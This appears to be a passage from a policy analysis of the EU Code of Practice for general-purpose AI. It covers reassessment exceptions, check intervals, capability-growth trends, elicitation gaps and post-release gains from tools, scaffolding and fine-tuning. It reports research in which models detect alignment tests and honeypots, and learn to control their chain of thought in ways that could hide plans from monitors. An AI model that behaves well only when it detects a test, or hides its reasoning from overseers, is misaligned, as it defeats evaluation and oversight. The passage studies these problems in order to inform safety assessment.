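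A provider would probably prefer a narrower reading, in which only its own changes count. The AI Office could object that this reading would exempt every model the provider has not changed, even if people now use it in ways that nobody tested.

The provider could repeat its August tests to find out whether M's capabilities have changed, but the same tests on the same parameters should give almost the same scores. It would learn more by testing M with the best prompts and tools that customers have developed since then. The exception is supposed to spare the provider much of that work, and the Code does not expressly require any test before a provider relies on the exception.

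The exception has no condition on the number of users or the strength of the safeguards. M could grow from one million users to 100 million and still qualify. The provider would still have a separate duty to update the report if a material change in M's use undermined the justification.

The provider can skip M's update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Suppose it plans to release such a model, N, on 20 March. The AI Office will then receive a report on N instead. If N slips to May, the exception should no longer apply, because the release is no longer less than a month away. The Code does not set a new deadline for M's overdue report.

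N should also be a separate model. If N comes from M's pre-training run, the Commission treats it as a version of M, which is already on the market, so the exception does not clearly cover N. The provider could argue that "model" means a single version when the Code compares models. The dispute would matter little if N's assessment was nearly complete.

The exception based on a **safe reference model** applies under the same conditions that let a provider go without outside evaluators. A company's best model will seldom meet the benchmark condition, which requires it to score no higher than the reference model. The exception is more useful for a smaller model built from M, with M as the reference.

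If the provider later discovers that M's risks are not acceptable, M no longer counts as a safe reference. The provider then has up to six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped on the smaller model. If it discovered this on 10 January 2028, it would have until 10 July. It would have to act sooner if it had reason to think the smaller model was unsafe too.

### Older models that people still use

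The six-month duty applies only to a provider's most capable models. Once N is on sale, M may no longer be one of them, even if M has far more users. The Code does not define how close to the provider's top model another model must be to count.

The second exception widens this gap. If N comes out on 20 March 2028, the provider can skip M's March update because N is coming, and afterwards M may no longer need one. M's only full assessment could then be the one from August 2027, even if customers still use M in 2030. A company that releases a clearly better model every six months might never have to reassess an older one just because time has passed.

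This is less serious if the older model, M, is much weaker than its successor, N, because anyone looking for dangerous help would probably use N. But M could be the more dangerous of the two if N has stronger safeguards, or if M is built into systems that are hard to replace.

The provider must still monitor M, report serious incidents and reassess M if something undermines its justification. The Commission's broad definition of a model can also help, because M and N would be versions of one model if N came from M's pre-training run. Each six-month assessment would then have to cover older versions in wide use. This would not apply if N had its own pre-training run.

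### The yearly review of the Framework

A signatory must assess its Framework every 12 months, counted from when it places the model on the market. For M, the first review is due by 1 September 2028. The signatory must review the Framework sooner if it has grounds to believe the Framework may no longer be adequate. The Code's examples of such grounds include near misses as well as serious incidents.

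In the review, the provider first assesses whether its processes suit the risks of its models, both as the models are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It then checks whether it followed its own rules, records each failure and the reason for it, and makes a plan to fix anything that might lead to another failure.

No exception applies to this review, so M's provider must carry it out even if it has skipped every six-month update. The review covers the company's methods and does not require new tests of M. For example, the provider could find that analysts had taken three weeks to pass on a warning about a suspicious account, and set a limit of 24 hours. It would then have to update the Framework with that limit without undue delay.

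## Can a dangerous capability appear between two development checks and go unnoticed?

Yes, a provider can miss a dangerous capability if its checks are too far apart or its tests are too weak to detect it. The European Commission's Code sets no maximum interval between checks during development, and the lighter-touch evaluations that providers run at trigger points don't have to meet the Code's quality standards.

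Testing more often shortens the wait for the next check but helps little if the provider repeats the same inadequate test.

### How fast capabilities are rising

METR measures progress with a "time horizon". If a model has a five-hour horizon, it succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert five hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest time horizon of any model doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Progress has since sped up. The title of a post on the online forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, implies a doubling every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gave the doubling time as four months when METR updated its chart in November 2026.

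Suppose a provider starts a new round of tests six months after its last results, and each round takes a month. It then has seven months between one result and the next. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. Shorter gaps leave less room for growth:

| Doubling time | Growth in 2 months | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
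| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months (hypothetical) | 2 times | 4 times | 11 times |

A provider whose best model manages three-hour hacking challenges could have one that manages ten-hour challenges by the next result, which would put it past the eight-hour risk tier in METR's sample Framework. At the older seven-month doubling time, the new model would manage only six-hour challenges and stay below the tier.

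These figures compare finished models from different dates. A single model can improve much faster during training because it starts with no abilities. In the earlier example, Model M went from one-hour to three-hour challenges as its training compute doubled from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That doubling takes just over three weeks in a twelve-week pre-training run at a steady pace. Checking every two months would be far too slow for this stage, which is a good reason to use compute triggers during pre-training.

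### How reliable the trend is

The doubling time is more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that is nearly five months of progress.

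Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Using an 80% success threshold, he compared time horizons (the length of tasks a model can complete) extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

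This is a serious objection to using time horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is weaker for some kinds of misuse, because an employer needs reliable work, while a criminal can let a model try a hundred times and needs only one success. A provider should still check whether its hacking challenges resemble real networks before assuming that a longer horizon means proportionately greater danger.

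### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same set of OpenAI's own computer code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it previously did in a year.

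The steep line has several possible explanations. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years and then, around March 2026, finished a model that combined two years of research. On this view, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

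Two broader capability indexes show no matching break. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported.

Even if gw is right and the break was a one-off, it is a problem for a provider that bases its trigger points on its own history. A company with similar figures could have concluded from its 2022 to 2025 records that its base models improve slowly, and justified long intervals between checks just before the pace changed.

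AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it examined this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

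### Do dangerous abilities appear suddenly?

If abilities grow smoothly, a provider can anticipate a risk tier several checks before the model reaches it, but if they appear suddenly, a model can look harmless at one check and be dangerous at the next.

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

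Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets no marks unless every digit of an answer is right, steady improvement can look like no progress followed by a sudden jump. When the three gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

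Suppose a cyber-attack has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and each step is equally hard:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A provider that scores only complete attacks would see almost no improvement until the model got each step right about 70% of the time. Scoring the individual steps would show the improvement much earlier, so the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is useful for designing tests. But the danger is still not gradual, because a hospital is harmed when the whole attack works, and the success rate for whole attacks does rise sharply.

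Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another way a smooth improvement can look like a leap. The study used results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AIs. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the time people need. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A provider that spaces its checks by multiples of the horizon should not assume that each multiple takes the same amount of improvement.

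Researchers can now predict general ability better than particular abilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But a provider cannot tell from a forecast of general strength whether the model will be able to design a virus. Commenting on an OpenAI graph, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase).

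A provider can therefore use compute or loss to decide when to look for new abilities, but it has to test for each dangerous ability separately.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Compute triggers work best when ability rises with total compute. This may not hold for reinforcement learning, where a small amount of well-chosen training can add a lot of ability.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An assessment trigger based on pretraining loss would have registered almost no change. A trigger at every doubling of total compute would have prompted an assessment only if the extra training had at least doubled the total.

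A similar pattern appears among models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models and adjusted for the loss of their base models. At a fixed loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress would not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' private models.

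Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, where models had only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A provider that used only a test like this at its trigger points could have missed the acceleration.

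Companies also adopt new methods at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning might explain both, with Anthropic adopting it later. If so, a company's past record is least useful for deciding how far apart its checks should be just after it changes its training method, when it most needs that guidance.

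Model M shows how a provider could adapt. Suppose all of its training after pre-training, 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is reinforcement learning. The provider could test at every doubling of the reinforcement learning compute, counted separately from the total:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute |
|---|---|
| 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
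| 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The provider would test M four times while M's total compute rose by less than 10%. Under METR's sample Framework, it would test M after each training phase, which works well if the phases are short. If M's reinforcement learning were one long phase, the provider might get no result until that phase ended.

### What a quick test can miss

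The Code's elicitation standard applies only to full assessments. At a trigger point, a provider may simply ask the model a fixed set of questions and have software mark the answers.

A check can miss a capability because of weak elicitation, which means that testers did too little to bring the capability out. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) examined how well models follow instructions about what they write in their chain of thought, an ability that may help them hide their plans from people who read it. METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of such instructions and then tested them on different kinds of task. Their average score rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, so a quick test without fine-tuning would have found only a third of the ability that METR brought out with modest effort.

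Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known, automatically marked programming benchmark. A provider should not treat every high score as a dangerous ability, but a false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, while a missed ability can affect the public.

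Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a better model cannot score much higher. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to tell strong models apart. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals over 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The test could therefore have missed a large jump.

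Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of developing the tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, but still concluded that capabilities were getting harder to measure. AI does not yet solve the problem. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

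A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often detected that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave.

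This finding matters most for loss of control, where the provider needs to know how a model tends to behave when it detects no sign of a test. A quick automated test is likely to look artificial, because realistic settings take time to build. The finding does not show that models hide their abilities, since a model can tell an alignment test from a capability test without deliberately failing either.

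### How long a weak test delays discovery

A simple calculation shows the combined effect of the spacing and strength of checks. Suppose a provider runs a check every T months, each check has a probability p of detecting a new ability, and the ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two checks.

On average, the provider waits T/2 months for the next check. It needs 1/p checks on average to detect the ability, so after the first one it needs another 1/p − 1, each T months apart. The mean delay is:

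T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With a check every two months and a 50% chance of detection, the mean delay is 2 × (2 − 0.5), or three months. Other combinations give these average delays:

| Chance of detection at each check | Check every month | Check every 2 months | Check every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 25% | 3.5 months | 7 months | 14 months |
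| 10% | 9.5 months | 19 months | 38 months |

If the provider in the two-month example tested every month instead, the average delay would fall from three months to one and a half. If it kept the two-month interval but used a perfect test, the delay would fall to one month. In this model, doubling the chance of detection always shortens the delay more than halving the interval. But a better test may cost more, and a company that can automate a weak test cheaply might do well to run it every week.

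But the formula assumes that the checks are independent, and repeated runs of the same test usually are not. A biology quiz with no questions about a particular laboratory technique will miss the model's skill at that technique every time.

Suppose a quick test always detects half of the dangerous abilities a model might develop, but never detects the other half because they show only when the model has better tools. The chance of detecting a randomly chosen ability at the first check is 50%, as before. If the checks were independent, the chance of still missing it after five would be about 3%, but with this test it remains 50%. However often the provider repeats the test, it finds only the first half, after one month on average.

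A weak test may eventually detect a dangerous capability because the model improves so much that the capability shows even without good tools. By then the model could be well past the risk tier. A provider can do better by varying the tests. For example, it could run the quick questions at every trigger point and, at every third one, give a small team a week with the model, using different tools and prompts each time.

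### How much the safety margin has to cover

The Code's safety margin should cover some of these problems, during development as well as at release. It must be appropriate for the risk and take into account:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
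- the chance that safeguards fail or that someone gets round them

The Code gives no figure for the size of the margin, but a provider can work one out. Suppose its risk tier is an eight-hour hacking challenge and the horizon doubles every four months. To avoid crossing the tier before the next result, it should act when a model reaches these levels:

| Time between results | To allow for growth alone | To allow also for a measurement error of 2.3 times |
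|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 7 months | 2.4 hours | 1 hour |

The 2.3-fold error comes from ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's tasks, and a provider would need its own figure for hacking. A provider that tests every seven months would have to treat one-hour challenges as a warning sign for an eight-hour tier. Many developers would find that unworkable, because they would have to add costly safeguards long before most models needed them. Testing more often or more accurately would allow a smaller margin.

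During pre-training, the provider should base the margin on how fast the model improves with compute, because the slower calendar trend would make the margin too small. If M's ability triples with each doubling of compute, as in the earlier example, a provider that tests at every doubling should act once M reaches 2.7 hours, even if its measurements are perfect. M's three-hour result at 4 × 10^25 FLOP would already be above that level.

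A provider can add a margin only to scores for abilities it measures, so a margin doesn't help if the quick test can't detect a model's skill at, for example, a laboratory technique. In that case, the provider could assume that any large gain in general ability might bring a similar gain in the dangerous ability, and investigate before continuing. The Code's reference to past accuracy supports this approach. If a company's full assessments have repeatedly found more than its quick tests did, it should allow for that difference when a quick test gives a reassuring result.

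### Forecasts of the next risk tier

A signatory must estimate in its Framework, for each risk that has tiers, when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other providers. The signatory must explain its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

These forecasts could make the trigger points much more useful. Suppose a provider's best model can complete three-hour challenges and the next tier is eight hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model will reach that tier in just under six months. It would take about ten months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and less than three if it doubles every two. A provider that takes the fastest case seriously should not leave four months between checks.

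However, forecasts can go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By 5 March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts much too conservative. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from there, it would reach about 68 hours by the end of the year.

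Cotra works on AI forecasting and had allowed for faster progress than the long-run trend. A provider may forecast better because it has inside information about its next model, but it also has a commercial reason to expect dangerous tiers to be far away. The Code does not require signatories to track the accuracy of their past forecasts. Signatories must keep the Framework up to date, but the Code sets no interval for revising the forecasts apart from the yearly review.

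The Code doesn't expressly link the forecasts to the trigger points either, but a signatory could do so in its Framework. For example, it could commit to another check before the date by which it estimates a 5% chance that its model will have reached the next tier. After each check, it would update the forecast and move the next check if necessary.

### The six-month outlook in the Model Report

The six-month development outlook in each Model Report must describe in general terms the techniques and resources the signatory plans to use, including other AI models, and any new safeguards it intends to add.

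This lets the AI Office ask questions early. If M's report mentioned a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the office could ask whether the trigger points still made sense, since hacking ability might improve a lot with only a small rise in total compute.

For a company's first model with systemic risk, the outlook comes too late to help during development, because the first Model Report is due only at release. For later models, the previous model's report may describe their development in advance. But the Code treats information about future plans as subject to change and does not require a signatory to correct the outlook each time its plans change.

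Six months is also a long time at the current pace. gw estimates from public information that about five or six months separated OpenAI's model of around March 2026 from GPT-6.2 or an internal model with the same pre-training. If that is right, a company could finish one model, write its outlook and complete the next major model before the outlook expired. The AI Office would have to rely on the company's general description throughout the next model's development.

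### Pairing capability triggers with safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes improving the checks by combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for harmful behaviour. Vanschoren argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. For example, it might do only moderately well on general tests and still readily help with a cyber-attack.

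Vanschoren suggests testing in two stages. The first would use fairly cheap capability tests on all general-purpose models, and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. The second would use more rigorous tests for specific risks on models that scored above a capability threshold, showed a warning sign, or were meant for high-risk uses.

He designed this scheme to help decide which models count as having systemic risk, and it does not cover when providers should test. But a provider could adapt it for its own trigger points. M's provider would run a short capability test and a short safety test at each point, and look more closely if either result changed markedly. This could catch a change in M's behaviour even if its abilities stayed the same. Catching such changes matters because a model's behaviour can raise concerns, as it did before OpenAI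 decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Safety tests are less mature than capability tests. Vanschoren describes tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, and he warns that fixed benchmarks become obsolete as models advance. He suggests that the authorities should probably update safety benchmarks every six months, the same interval he recommends for capability benchmarks. If capabilities double every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 2.8 between updates. Work by Girit and colleagues also suggests that a model that can recognise an alignment test may pass it without being safe. M's provider could therefore treat a bad safety result as a reason to investigate, but it should not let a good one override a warning from the capability test.

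## How much can a released model gain without retraining?

On some tasks, a released model can gain the equivalent of a year's progress without any change to its parameters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models could handle hacking tasks of about two hours when each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, and of about 14 hours when the limit was 50 million. A provider can find much of this kind of gain before release by testing with a higher token limit. It is less likely to anticipate tools that customers build after release, and it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

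### An early estimate, in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, act and check its results), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better data for fine-tuning. To compare techniques that helped with different tasks, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase.

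Model M took 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a fivefold gain would be like training it with 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than two doublings, and a twentyfold gain is more than four. If M's provider tests at every doubling of training compute, these gains would not prompt a test, because M's training compute would not change.

The figures are a poor guide to today's models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and developers now train models to reason at length and use tools before release, so today's test scores probably already include part of these gains. The gains from different techniques also can't be multiplied together. If one technique gives a fivefold increase on mathematics and another gives a fivefold increase on web searches, using both does not give a 25-fold increase on any task.

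### More computing time for each task

AISI's two-hour and 14-hour figures are time horizons at an 80% success rate. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the sevenfold rise from two to 14 hours equals about 13 months of progress at that rate. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A model with a 14-hour horizon would be well past the eight-hour risk tier in METR's sample Framework, while one with a two-hour horizon might not reach it, even though METR requires only a 50% success rate.

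A low token limit can also hide that a model can finish a task. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so with a cap of 10 million, every model would have got only part of the way.

Larger token budgets need not cost much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI also found that older models soon stopped improving with extra tokens, while those released since November 2025 kept improving. A provider whose earlier models gained little from larger budgets should therefore check whether its newer ones gain more.

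The gains depend on the subject. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved results on two programming benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's results levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI's explanation is that extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. If so, extra time should improve a model's hacking more than its planning of biological experiments, which may take weeks to produce results and need somebody to do the laboratory work.

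The provider controls the computing time in its own chatbot, but it has less control over customers who build their own software on the model. If the provider lets M work for an hour at a time, a customer can save M's notes and start another session, or run 100 sessions in parallel. Falling prices also let customers buy more tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose each doubling adds four points on some set of tasks. If the price per token falls to an eighth, a customer who spends the same amount gets three doublings and gains 12 points, without any change to the model.

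### Scaffolding, teams of agents and better prompts

The effects of scaffolding and computing time are hard to separate, because a model needs suitable software to use a long session well. AISI gave its models a tool that compressed their earlier work so that they could keep track of more of it. AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the models.

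Some of the most striking results from a better set-up are in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model worked out, at a cost of roughly $100,000 each:

| | AES with seven of its ten rounds | HAWK |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A weakened version of a very widely used encryption method | A proposed method for signing digital messages |
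| Set-up | Software that let the model propose ideas and test them by experiment | Several agents exchanging messages, with mathematical software and published research |
| Time | About a week | About 60 hours |
| Result | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best known | About 67 million times less work to break the smallest version |

Neither result threatens systems in use today. HAWK is only a candidate for a standard, and the other attack does not work on the full version of AES.

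In the first runs of the work that led to the AES result, the model stopped and reported that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then wrote that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas. Over the following days it received three more substantive messages, mostly telling it to stick to the target and look for something worth publishing. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not produce the result.

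In the HAWK work, one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible and a second found a way to use it. That suggests a team can recover from one member's mistake, but Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done with the same budget, so the result doesn't show how much the team added. The person directing the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

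These examples show how far one model's results can depend on the set-up and on a few sentences of encouragement, and customers can experiment with both. They are not examples of customers finding something after a release, however. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written the day after Anthropic's announcement, called Mythos "(still) unreleased".

A provider that runs the model on its own servers sees the requests, so it has some chance of noticing a new method. An account that uses a billion tokens in a week, as the AES work did, should stand out. The provider may still not know what the customer's software does with the answers, especially if the software also sends part of the work to another company's model.

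### New tools

The provider knows most about the tools it adds itself. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", a product consisting of always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day may take many more actions between human checks, so a provider has to ask whether its original assessment assumed closer supervision. It can do so before the launch, because it chooses the date.

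The system card also shows why describing an ability without mentioning the tools it requires can be misleading. OpenAI concluded before release that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, provided it had "the right tools and access". A customer who later supplied those tools would be using an ability that OpenAI had already reported.

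Customers' tools are harder to foresee. M's provider can test M with a web browser and a programming environment, since many customers will use them, but it is unlikely to have tested M with the software that controls a particular chemical plant. If M runs on the provider's servers, the provider can often see that such a tool exists, because the customer's software has to describe it to M, but the provider can't see this if the customer has downloaded M.

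### Fine-tuning a downloaded model

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it is a form of retraining, but Davidson and colleagues found that it typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. For M, 1% is 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who fine-tuned a downloaded copy with that much compute would use less than a thirtieth of the Commission's indicative threshold for becoming a provider.

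In METR's experiments, modest fine-tuning roughly tripled models' scores for controlling their chain of thought. That is a narrow skill, and the gain is weak evidence about how much fine-tuning would add to a model's knowledge of viruses.

The purpose of the fine-tuning also matters. If someone trains M to stop refusing questions about hacking, M's hacking ability stays the same, but more people can use it. The provider should already know how capable that version is, because a full assessment must cover versions with few or no safeguards. Training M on thousands of laboratory records that the provider never had may teach it something new, and the provider could only have estimated that effect by fine-tuning M on similar material.

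A provider cannot undo the release of a downloadable model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are unacceptable, but none of these steps deletes the copies on other people's computers. The Code also defines post-market monitoring as ending when the provider retires the model from the market. M's provider could take down the download page in 2029 and stop monitoring, even if thousands of people still used their copies.

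This affects how large the safety margin has to be. For a model on the provider's own servers, the margin has to cover gains made before the provider can reassess the model and restrict it. For a downloadable model, it has to cover gains from better scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning methods for as long as people keep using the copies. It helps to hold back the parameters at first, which is one of the safeguards the Code suggests. M's provider could offer M only through its own servers for six months, see what customers do with it, and then decide whether to publish the parameters.

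### The old ciphers of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, people with little training in codebreaking used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The work took six hours, and Church said he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

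The dates make this a less clear example of users finding an ability that nobody knew a released model had. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the rollout began on 3 September. Church published his full solution on 18 September, according to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026). He therefore solved the cipher within 15 days of the model's release, and there is no sign that the model became better at codebreaking in that time. The most likely explanation for the wave of solutions is that people tried new models on old puzzles soon after the models arrived.

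Earlier models could do some of this too. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, could solve selected examples from a collection of encrypted postcards, most of which used simple ciphers. On 31 August, Jaff (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that the Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. Jaff had tried for months to get other leading models to solve an important cipher, without a verified success. He encouraged Fable 5.1 by telling it to read about its own mathematical achievements, and steered it away from the hardest puzzles. The clue turned out to be simple, and he thinks other models might have found it too. Nobody has shown how much of the progress came from better models and how much from better instructions. Showing this would require running the older models with the newer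 prompts.

Reading a letter from 1809 is not a systemic risk, since nobody relies on its cipher today, but a provider might still treat the news as a reason to test for related skills that do matter. A suitable test existed before GPT-6 Astra came out. In July, Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, pointed to a benchmark of 191 tasks on modern methods of encryption and related techniques. Five leading models broke 65% to 86% of the methods with known practical weaknesses. Each also broke 6 to 12 full-strength methods for which no practical attack was known. Anyone can download one of the five, GLM-5.2.

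### What testing before release can reveal

Under one of the Code's recitals, providers should assess the model together with the software others may build it into and the computing resources it will have when it answers, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. In a full assessment, testers must also match the skill of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. They can do this by varying the computing time, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

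These duties cover most of the gains in this section, at least in part:

| Source of the gain | Who can bring it about | Could testing before release reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| More computing time | The provider and its customers | Mostly, if testers raise the limit until the results level off |
| Scaffolding and teams of agents | Anyone with access | Yes for known designs, no for later inventions |
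| Better prompts | Any user | Partly, if testers persist after early failures |
| The provider's own new tool | The provider | Yes, if it has already planned the tool |
| A customer's tool | The customer | Yes for common tools, seldom for specialised ones |
| Fine-tuning a downloaded copy | Anyone with a copy | Partly, if testers fine-tune the model themselves |

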